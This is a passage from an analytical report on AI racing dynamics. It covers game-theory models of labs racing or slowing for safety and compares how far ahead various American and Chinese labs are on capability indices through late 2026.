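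This reversal depends on the level of risk. A leader at the edge of safety slows down if the risk is high enough, however far behind its rival is, but never slows down for long if the risk is low enough. A leader whose technology is already far ahead of safety research may keep racing anyway, because existing systems remain dangerous during a pause and safety research would take too long to catch up. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely, but no realistic speed rules out a race, because racing remains stable at low enough risk even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

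Fudenberg and Koh describe *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a working paper on international races by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, as modelling a risky technology that competitors learn more about by waiting. Where that is true, a long lead gives the leader time to learn before the follower catches up, which is an argument for a wide gap.

Hidden capabilities weaken restraint more the longer cheating goes unnoticed. Suppose two equally advanced firms have agreed to keep to the pace of safety research, which is half their top speed, and one secretly returns to full speed. The other notices only when the first hidden model is released. If that takes one unit of time, the cheating firm is half a unit ahead, and it keeps that lead permanently because both firms then race at the same top speed.

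With the same example values and a constant risk of disaster whenever capabilities exceed safety, keeping the agreement earns each firm 0.400. Cheating earns 0.345 if the rival finds out immediately, 0.372 if it finds out after 0.2 units of time, and 0.410 after one unit. The agreement fails if detection takes longer than about 0.61 units. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten this delay by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, see their unreleased models. That would help most between evenly matched competitors, because a firm trying to honour an agreement needs to know quickly if its rival has pulled ahead.

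### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe before a lab will accept it. This separates the contest for the prize from the danger that each lab ignores because it falls on its rivals. A lab acting for the whole industry would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%, just enough to make up for getting its money later. Each of three racing labs would require 8.3%. (The percentages measure accumulated hazard, which is close to percentage points of probability when the risk is small.)

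The table shows what happens in Gan's main example, in which racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, when one or both of the forces are removed:

| What drives the labs | Reduction in risk needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest and the ignored danger | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| The contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
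| The ignored danger only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 5.8% |

(The risk under a common rule falls further, to 4.1%, if labs also spend a quarter of their computing power on safety.)

The contest and the ignored danger multiply each other's effects, so neither alone produces anything close to the full race. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates acts as if every benefit of speed, including a better chance of winning, were three times as large. This makes it hard to say how much of the added risk each force causes, because the answer depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it once labs already count all the danger they create closes only 39%. When racing carries a 25% risk, the figures are 69% and 20%.

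Competition also limits how much one lab can reduce the risk by acting alone. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would bring.

In Gan's calculations, the risk rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan assumes that each new lab adds its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed total among the firms. When they give each firm more resources, artificial general intelligence always arrives sooner, but whether it becomes more dangerous depends on the size of the market. The effect on danger reverses at a critical market size, beyond which firms compete for a prize that has negative value to them. Taking computing power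 away from developers would therefore slow a race without necessarily making it safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can help in some circumstances.

### A level race and a persistent follower

Gan solves the model only for labs that are level, but the formula for winning the prize also works for unequal ones. Each month of head start raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%, so a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning. How much a lab gains by hurrying depends on how far one more month would improve its chances and on how much it already stands to lose in a catastrophe. With Gan's values, in which the prize is worth three times what each lab has at stake anyway, finishing a month earlier adds the following to a lab's expected payoff:

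| Number of labs | Level | One year behind | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.3% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Three (the other two level with each other) | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

In a race between two labs, one that falls a year behind becomes slightly more eager to hurry, because it has less to lose, while the leader becomes much less eager. The follower's eagerness peaks at about nine months behind and then declines. At three years behind it is only 1.1%, because gaining a month hardly improves the lab's chances. With three labs, each is most eager when all are level. These figures leave out how the labs would respond to each other, so they measure the temptation to hurry rather than the final speed of the race.

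Putting the experiment and the models side by side gives no general rule that the closer race is the more dangerous one:

| Source | If competitors are level | If one stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Players tend to copy a rival's unsafe move | The follower may take more risks and the leader fewer, on weak evidence |
| *To regulate or not* | Recklessness spreads in a short race unless the risk is high; carefulness usually spreads in a long one | A careful follower loses a short race but can live with second place in a long one |
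| Fudenberg and Koh | At middling risk, both restraint and racing are stable | The follower races, and a larger lead makes the leader less willing to wait |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More firms sharing the same resources spend more of them on speed | The result concerns the number of firms, not the distance between them |
| Gan | Three labs are most tempted to hurry | In a race of two, a follower a year behind is slightly more tempted and the leader much less |

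Much of the disagreement depends on whether a losing developer can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the most capable firm's can. On either assumption, a reckless follower is dangerous mainly because of how the leader reacts to it, at least until it catches up. Gan assumes that any lab can cause a catastrophe, including the one in last place. If that is right, the follower could still cause one even when the gap is wide enough to ease the pressure on the leader. The danger would be greatest if falling behind also made the follower careless.

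## How close are the leading American labs to each other?

Which of these models fits the American labs depends on how far apart the labs are. In Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's best released model was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's, or about three weeks of progress at 14 points a year. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta were roughly five to seven months behind.

### Who has led, and for how long

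GPT-4 held the top ECI score for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026. They held the top score for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times. That exaggerates the turnover, because about half of the new leaders were OpenAI models replacing other OpenAI models. In the September scores, the lead passed from one company to another only nine times:

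| Date | New leader | Model | Margin over the old record (points) | Days the company stayed ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.1 | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 6.6 | 194 |
| 25 March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 22 |
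| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 2.4 | 216 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.0 | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | 86 |

The number of lead changes depends slightly on the edition of the index. In the scores Epoch AI used for its own count, Fable 5 fell just short of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (161.0 to 161.3), which leaves eight changes. In that edition, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record on 5 February 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex beat it the same day. Including that lead of less than a day brings the total to ten.

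A company that took the lead held it for a median of twelve weeks. OpenAI led for 80% of the days between February 2024 and June 2026, including three stretches of about six or seven months. xAI and Meta never led.

Most of these changes were also too small to be certain. Only o1-mini took the lead by more than three points, and the 90% intervals around these models' scores are mostly three to seven points wide. Epoch AI acknowledges that it treats any increase as a change at the top, and that several leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

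### How long a record stands

A useful measure of the distance between labs is how long each record stood before another American lab matched it. This is the forward-looking gap on the day of release, now measurable in hindsight. Time in the lead is a poor measure because a company can stay on top for months with a rival just behind it.

Thirteen models set a record, from o1-mini to Fable 5. Another American lab typically took a little over three months to match each record. The median falls to 69 days if a score within one point counts as a match, which is Epoch AI's rule for ties between countries.

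Counting near-ties as catching up makes a large difference in some cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat OpenAI's o3 after 216 days, but xAI's Grok 4 had come within a fifth of a point of o3 after 84. American rivals took a long time to catch OpenAI's o1-mini whether or not near-ties count. Google came within half a point after 131 days, and Anthropic passed o1-mini after 165, five weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek had. But OpenAI beat Gemini 3 Pro in only 23 days.

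These waits are measured from the day a lab sets a new record, when the gap is usually widest. The lead a lab gains by setting a record has usually lasted between one and four months.

### From the second lab to the fifth

The next table compares each American lab's best released model in the September data. The last column gives lower and upper bounds on the backward-looking gap between release dates, as in the example of DeepSeek's R1.

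| Lab | Best model | Score (90% interval) | Points behind | Months at 14 points a year | Months by release dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 0.8 | 0.7 | None |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.3–6.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.2–8.0 |
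| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 7.3 | 6.3 | 5.9–7.8 |

OpenAI has no backward-looking gap, because it reached its score 47 days before Anthropic first did. The other three labs look further behind when measured by release dates than by points. Anthropic's best score had not risen since June, so they had gained on it in points, but the frontier had passed their level many months earlier.

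The order of the last three is uncertain, since only two points separate them and their intervals overlap. Google's entry came from its smaller, cheaper Flash line.

A different index gives a very different order. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, followed by Meta, xAI, two Chinese companies and then Google. Google, which was third among American labs on the other index, was last among them on this one. Meta had released a newer model by then, which explains some of its rise, but the rest presumably comes from the index's emphasis on tasks for AI agents.

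Each lab's position also moves between releases, which a single day's ranking doesn't show. The table below gives the range of each lab's lag, measured against a straight trend line for the frontier. The line rises 15 points a year in the earlier period. In the later period it follows Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, extended past June 2026. A lab is ahead of the line if its model scored higher than the trend predicted for that date.

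| Lab | 2024 to February 2026 | September 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 months ahead to 5.7 behind | 1.3 months ahead to 4.0 behind |
| Anthropic | 1.2 to 7.1 months behind | 0.4 months ahead to 6.5 behind |
| Google DeepMind | 0.6 months ahead to 7.2 behind | 0.9 to 8.3 months behind |
| xAI | 1.0 to 11.5 months behind | 3.5 to 9.3 months behind |
| Meta | 5.0 to 19.5 months behind | 5.9 to about 20 months behind |

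Anthropic was 6.5 months behind the line in late September 2025 and slightly ahead of it the following June. Google fell from less than a month behind in November 2025 to more than eight months behind in August 2026. Meta was about 20 months behind just before it released Muse Spark in April 2026, because its best model was the year-old Llama 4. The release immediately cut its lag to six months. A lab in fourth or fifth place can therefore narrow the gap faster than its average lag suggests.

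These figures may underrate Anthropic. After general capability, the strongest pattern in the benchmark results separates Claude models from the others. The ECI reduces the results to a single score, so it misses whatever Claude is distinctively good at.

### Two days in September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Fable 5.1 at 164 points and Astra at 166.

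OpenAI and Anthropic released their models two days apart. At 14 points a year, the two-point difference between them equals about 1.7 months of progress. Anthropic took 67 days, or 2.2 months, to set a new record with Fable 5.2. The two-day gap is the least informative measure because companies choose when to release, and labs that finish models months apart can still announce them in the same week. The other two figures are fairly close, which suggests that OpenAI's real lead was about two months.

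It is less clear how much of that advantage was measurement error. Two points is small compared with the width of Fable 5's interval, though such intervals may overstate the uncertainty of a direct comparison. Epoch AI has since switched to Bayesian estimation, which allows direct comparisons between models (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Using the new method, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released later in September.

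So OpenAI was almost certainly ahead on 3 September, and there is about a one in four chance that Anthropic caught up again before the end of the month. The 99% doesn't measure the size of the lead, which remains hard to estimate. By November, Epoch AI's score for Astra had risen from 166 to 169, a larger change than the gap between the two models in September.

Astra's overall lead also didn't extend to every subject. In Lee's breakdown, Astra set a record in mathematics with 170 points, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164. That fits the complaint that a single score underrates Claude. A developer that wants AI to speed up its own research may care more about the software score. Artificial Analysis also ranked Fable 5.1 ahead that week.

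### The order in November and December 2026

Three American labs released new flagship models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out on the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, on the 18th.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, five points above GPT-6 Astra. That gap equals 4.3 months of progress at the usual rate and is the largest margin by which any company has taken the lead since o1-mini in 2024. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra eight days later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists those two models as the top two on the ECI, so Anthropic and OpenAI were still ahead of everyone else.

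Artificial Analysis has scores for all three labs. It gives Fable 5.2 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The scores in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. (These points have no fixed value in months, and the index changes too often to compare them with scores from the summer.)

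Even the three-point lead depends on how much the user is willing to spend. Developers offer settings that control how long a model reasons before it answers, and Fable 5.2 scores 65 only at the highest. The blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the top models tie at 62 one setting lower. A lab can also match its rivals on benchmarks and still have a worse product. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and most people's reactions to it have been negative.

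Google has recovered the most ground. On the Artificial Analysis index, it rose from last of the five American labs in September to third in November, two points behind OpenAI. Carbon scored three points more than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released 68 days earlier, so Google was at most about two months behind OpenAI on this index. In August, the ECI had put Google five or six months behind the frontier. Neon may have narrowed the gap further. In *AI #196*, thezvi calls the feedback on it remarkably positive, but that feedback consists of early impressions, not test results.

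There is less evidence on Meta and xAI. Meta released Muse Wonder in October with some excellent benchmark results, but thezvi, in *AI #190*, found the way Meta presented them suspicious. In November it released Muse Ember, a very cheap model for repetitive tasks. According to Artificial Analysis, only Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have models among those that offer the best performance for their price. xAI's last ECI score is the 156 that Grok 4.6 received in August, which is 18 points below Fable 5.2's. The August and November scales differ slightly, but a gap of that size would equal more than a year of progress. By late November thezvi was suggesting that SpaceX should probably give up the race and rent out its computing power.

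### Is Anthropic pulling away?

Trend lines fitted by scaling01 in July 2026 show OpenAI improving by 14.3 ECI points a year and Anthropic by 25, or 18.1 without Mythos Preview. If those rates continued, Anthropic would gain 3.8 to 10.7 points on OpenAI each year, equal to about three to nine months of progress at OpenAI's rate.

Fable 5.2 fits the steeper of these lines. Starting from Fable 5's score in June, Anthropic would have reached 170 points on 9 November at the slower rate and 173 at the faster one. It reached 174, though some of the gain may come from changes in the index, since Astra's score also rose between editions. Bogaart and colleagues mention, as one possible explanation, that AI now contributes to AI research and could be speeding up progress. If so, the lab with the best model would improve fastest and its lead would keep growing. But they stress that Fable 5.2 is a single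 data point.

A simpler reason for Anthropic's steep line is that the lab was catching up. In September 2025 it was more than six months behind the trend, and a lab can only close that gap by improving faster than the leader. Extending the line past the point where Anthropic catches up assumes that it will keep improving as quickly once it leads. Since 2024, OpenAI has led three times for about six months or more, and a rival overtook it each time.

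The most recent records also give no sign that leads are getting longer. The four that labs set between February and June 2026 stood for 47 to 112 days, while those set in 2025 stood for 22 to 216. GPT-6 Astra's record stood for 67 days. A lab would have truly pulled ahead if it set a record and neither OpenAI nor Google came within a point of it for half a year.

### What the labs have not released

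All of these comparisons use released models, so they can miss a lead that a lab holds internally. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI score at 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. When Anthropic's staff got access to it on 24 February 2026, the best released model was OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, at 156. Anthropic may therefore have been almost five points ahead, or about four months, while the public scores showed OpenAI in the lead.

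Adding Mythos Preview to the record from that date splits OpenAI's 180-day lead in two. OpenAI leads for 75 days, then Anthropic for 58, then OpenAI for another 47 after it releases GPT-5.5 Pro, though its lead in this last period is well within the margin of error. The number of times the lead passes from one company to another rises from nine to eleven.

This comparison favors Anthropic because it sets one lab's unreleased model against other labs' released ones. OpenAI released the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro only nine days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, so OpenAI must already have had some version of GPT-5.4 Pro by then. scaling01 dates Mythos Preview from its announcement, partly because nobody outside the labs knows when the other models became available internally. Anthropic's staff may also have started with a weaker version than the one the company announced.

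The gap between two labs' released models is misleading when one lab holds its models back longer than the other. Equal delays roughly cancel out if the labs improve at the same pace, but if only one lab holds its models back for six weeks, the measured gap is wrong by 1.4 months, almost as much as OpenAI's measured lead in September. An error of that size matters much less in the race with China, where Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months.

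OpenAI holds models back too. It used GPT-6.2 internally before releasing it. Its safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model reached that level earlier. In July, scaling01 presumed that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had both finished training, about six weeks before either came out. If that was right, both labs were holding back their best models at the same time, and the errors in their public scores largely cancel out when the labs are compared.

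## How far behind the American frontier are Chinese models?

Most broad measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. That year, newspapers also reported a gap of only 3%, and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, claimed that a Chinese model was as good as anything American companies were selling. Converting all the figures to months resolves part of the conflict, and the rest comes from disagreement about which tests to trust.

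### Four months at best, fourteen at worst

Every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months, and it was widest before a Chinese model matched GPT-4.

The gap moves in jumps. In the December 2025 edition of the scores, Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, released on 25 July 2025, scored 145.3 points, ahead of the first version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come out four months earlier. Then Chinese progress stalled. Qwen3-Max in September, Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1 December all scored within a point of the July model. DeepSeek-V3.2 was two points short of OpenAI's o3, which was by then seven and a half months old. So the gap nearly doubled in about four months, mostly because China's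 best score barely changed.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of four months and eight points since January. This means that open models were matching scores closed models had reached about four months earlier, and that closed models had gained about eight points in the meantime. American labs were improving unusually fast that spring. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, an open-weight developer would have needed almost seven months to make up the difference.

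### The US government's estimate

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) found it about as capable as GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind the frontier. According to DeepSeek's own results, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only about two months old.

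CAISI's method resembles the ECI's, but it estimates a difficulty for each question instead of each benchmark. It also has no slopes, so it treats every question as separating strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI gives equal weight to five subjects (cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each test within a subject. It reports scores on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so if GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving a task, V4 Pro should solve it about 7% of the time.

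Almost all of that difference comes from three of the nine tests: ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles whose questions are not public; PortBench, a secret CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language; and CTF-Archive, a set of hacking challenges.

| Model | Average on the other six tests | Average on these three | CAISI's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 76% | 1,260 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87% | 56% | 999 |
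| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88% | 41% | 800 |

On the other six tests, V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek claimed, so the dispute about the eight months concerns only three tests.

There are good reasons to doubt CAISI's results. CAISI is part of the US government, which is a competitor in the race. Three tests carry half the weight in V4 Pro's result, partly because cyber security and abstract reasoning each depend on a single test. CAISI created two of the three, and it estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a sample of the tasks. Nobody outside CAISI can check the questions in PortBench. CAISI also limited how much text a model could process on long tasks, which may hurt models that reason at length. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites a study in which a DeepSeek model used 23 times as much text as an OpenAI model to get about the same result.

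There are equally good reasons to trust CAISI's tests. CAISI committed to them before it saw any results, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish. CAISI also ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the gap. Developers also can't train on secret questions. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a similar pattern without CAISI's data. Hindustan Times reports that, in his analysis, Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

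Ihle thinks that Chinese labs train their models towards benchmarks, perhaps without meaning to. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of Z.ai's August 2026 model, describes this as standard across the industry and says many companies buy data for the tests where they are behind. But it expects GLM-5.3 to be narrower than its American rivals. If that holds for Chinese models generally, both figures for V4 Pro may be about right, with a lag of two months on familiar kinds of work and eight months on unfamiliar ones.

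### One model, eight different gaps

Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, shows how much the choice of test matters, because so many people tested it. It came out in mid-June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with older American models, as does the UK's AI Security Institute in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Hindustan Times collects results from other tests. The gaps below all look backward from GLM-5.2's release:

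| Test | Source | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Office work, on a new exam | Hindustan Times | Under 2 |
| Artificial Analysis' general index | Hindustan Times | About 4 |
| Short cyber tasks | UK AISI | 4 |
| Cyber tests combined | CAISI | 4.3 |
| All subjects combined | CAISI | 6.1 |
| Simulated attacks on a network | UK AISI | Just under 7 |
| WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks, private) | Hindustan Times | About 7 |
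| SimpleBench (common-sense trick questions, private) | Hindustan Times | 12 |

The first row is the best evidence against explaining the scores simply as cheating. Artificial Analysis published the exam days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, so Z.ai couldn't have trained for it, yet the model beat the two-month-old GPT-5.5. The last row is the best evidence for that explanation. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi took a middle position, putting the gap at four to seven months but treating benchmark scores as a ceiling on the model's quality, since it would be worse at most things that benchmarks don't measure.

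China probably did not close the gap by two months between April and June, although CAISI's two estimates seem to show that it did. Outside cyber security, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two percentage points of each other on all seven tests that CAISI reported. A model released two months later with nearly the same scores should be further behind. GLM-5.2's better hacking results explain some of the apparent gain. Another likely cause is that the July results include no test of abstract reasoning, which was one of V4 Pro's worst subjects and made up a fifth of its score.

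The evidence of narrowing is better in cyber security, where UK AISI has used similar tests since 2023. It measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and the higher one from long simulated attacks, which UK AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. UK AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its setup for them.

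That estimate closely matches one from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that measures how long hacking tasks take human experts. The firm puts open models 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The length of task that the best models can complete has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could manage tasks about half as long as closed ones.

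All these comparisons set Chinese models against American ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. UK AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon open models will repeat those jumps.

### Kimi K3 and the question of catching up

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, appeared to have caught up with the American frontier. By scaling01's count, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks. None tested cyber security, biology or chemistry, and they included little serious mathematics.

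The British and American institutes' joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models, both at exploiting software flaws and at attacking a simulated company network. On average, it got about halfway through the network attack, while the best American models nearly finished. The institutes did not estimate the gap in months, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 uses only one benchmark. The comparison was with the newest American models, so the results are compatible with Kimi K3 matching the best American models of only a few months earlier.

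scaling01 tried to turn the general results into months. Epoch AI had not yet given Kimi K3 a score, so scaling01 first converted its Artificial Analysis score into ECI points, using models that have both. The conversion gave 158.3, with a wide margin. Epoch AI then published some early test results, on which Kimi K3 did worse than the conversion implied. In mathematics it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Calculating the ECI directly from those results and some of Moonshot's own gave 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2.

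Kimi K3's score fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, which puts the backward-looking gap between 4.4 and 5.3 months. The gap was probably near 5.3 months, because Kimi K3 scored much closer to GPT-5.3 Codex, the older model. Comparing the two countries' trend lines gave a gap of 6.1 months.

The forward-looking estimate asks when China will match Mythos Preview, which scaling01 puts at 161 points. Kimi K3 was 5.5 points short. Moonshot had been improving by 13.8 points a year, and at that rate 5.5 points take about 4.8 months, which leads to early December 2026. scaling01 started from Moonshot's fitted trend line instead of from Kimi K3's own score and got 23 December. Here are the three versions of the forecast, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April:

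| Whose trend continues | Date of matching Mythos Preview | Months after 7 April | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 | 7.1–10.6 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 | 6.6–12.5 |
| All Chinese labs together | 7 March 2027 | 11.0 | 8.7–14.4 |

More than three of those months had passed when Kimi K3 came out, so on Moonshot's trend the remaining wait was a little over five months. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published in December 2026 by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, still expects a Chinese equivalent of Mythos "within months". If none appears before the new year, the low end of these forecast ranges will have been too optimistic about China.

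The same analysis found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, where the trend lines have China overtaking the United States in late 2027. On the ECI, the trend lines never cross. scaling01 attributes the difference to the Artificial Analysis index consisting mainly of agent tasks and short programming problems, which are easy to train for. A defender of the index could reply that customers also pay for those tasks.

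### How 3% can equal many months

According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The 2.7% figure comes from Arena's human preference ratings. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) gives the ratings as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

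Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means that people prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. That lead is narrow, but expressing it as 2.7% is meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would raise the gap to 8.4% without changing people's preferences.

The ECI also has an arbitrary zero, so a percentage gap between two scores is a poor measure of the time between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, only 13% below GPT-5's 150, but the two were released almost 14 months apart. A model 3% below GPT-5 would be 4.5 points behind, or nearly four months at the current rate of progress.

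Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service for investors, has reported a shrinking gap between American and Chinese models all year. The gap was 9% in May and a record low of 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily reports that it was about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. Bloomberg Intelligence refers to the rankings of LiveBench, which scores models out of 100. If its percentages come from scores like those, the cap of 100 could narrow the gap as the leading models approach it.

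Suppose a leader has 162.5 ECI points and a follower has 155.5. The seven-point gap equals six months of progress. The table below uses the ECI's own formula to predict their scores on three tests with the same slope as ARC-AGI (0.21) but different levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty of the test | Follower's score | Leader's score | Follower's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 (easy for both) | 98.7% | 99.7% | 1% |
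| 145.4 | 89.3% | 97.3% | 8% |
| 159 (hard for both) | 32.4% | 67.6% | 52% |

The same six-month lag can therefore appear as a shortfall of 1% or 52%. The shortfall can also shrink without the follower catching up. If both developers improve by about ten points over nine months, the middle test becomes as easy for them as the top one is now, and the shortfall drops from 8% to 1% even though the follower is still six months behind. Some of the fall from 9% to 3% may have happened this way, though new Chinese models surely contributed. Replacing old tests with harder ones avoids the problem but creates breaks in the record. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to judge all models on one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

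El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test with the same ceiling. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build an online coffee shop, and most got a perfect score for function, so the test can't measure a gap in capability. The site cost $11.91 to build with the Chinese model Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Fable 5. For a business that needs such a site, the two models work equally well and Kimi K3 is the better buy. But governments worry about the hardest tasks, on which the models are furthest apart.

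### Who benefits from which number

Developers gain from results that make their models look close to the best. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding was between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Chinese state media have a similar interest. China Daily quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. The largest gap in Epoch AI's data is 14 months, which contradicts his figure of two to three years. But the same article also quotes Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese research academy, who concedes that Chinese models are weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools.

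It is harder to say what the American government wants. A large gap suggests that its restrictions on selling chips to China are working, and a small one is an argument against regulating American companies. According to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), Sacks said in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 was as good as the models "currently available" from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the country couldn't risk slowing its companies down. "Currently available" excludes Fable 5, which Anthropic had switched off because of a government order. 80,000 Hours quotes him on another occasion as saying that America led by six to nine months and concluding that "every month counts". So he drew much the same conclusion from both estimates.

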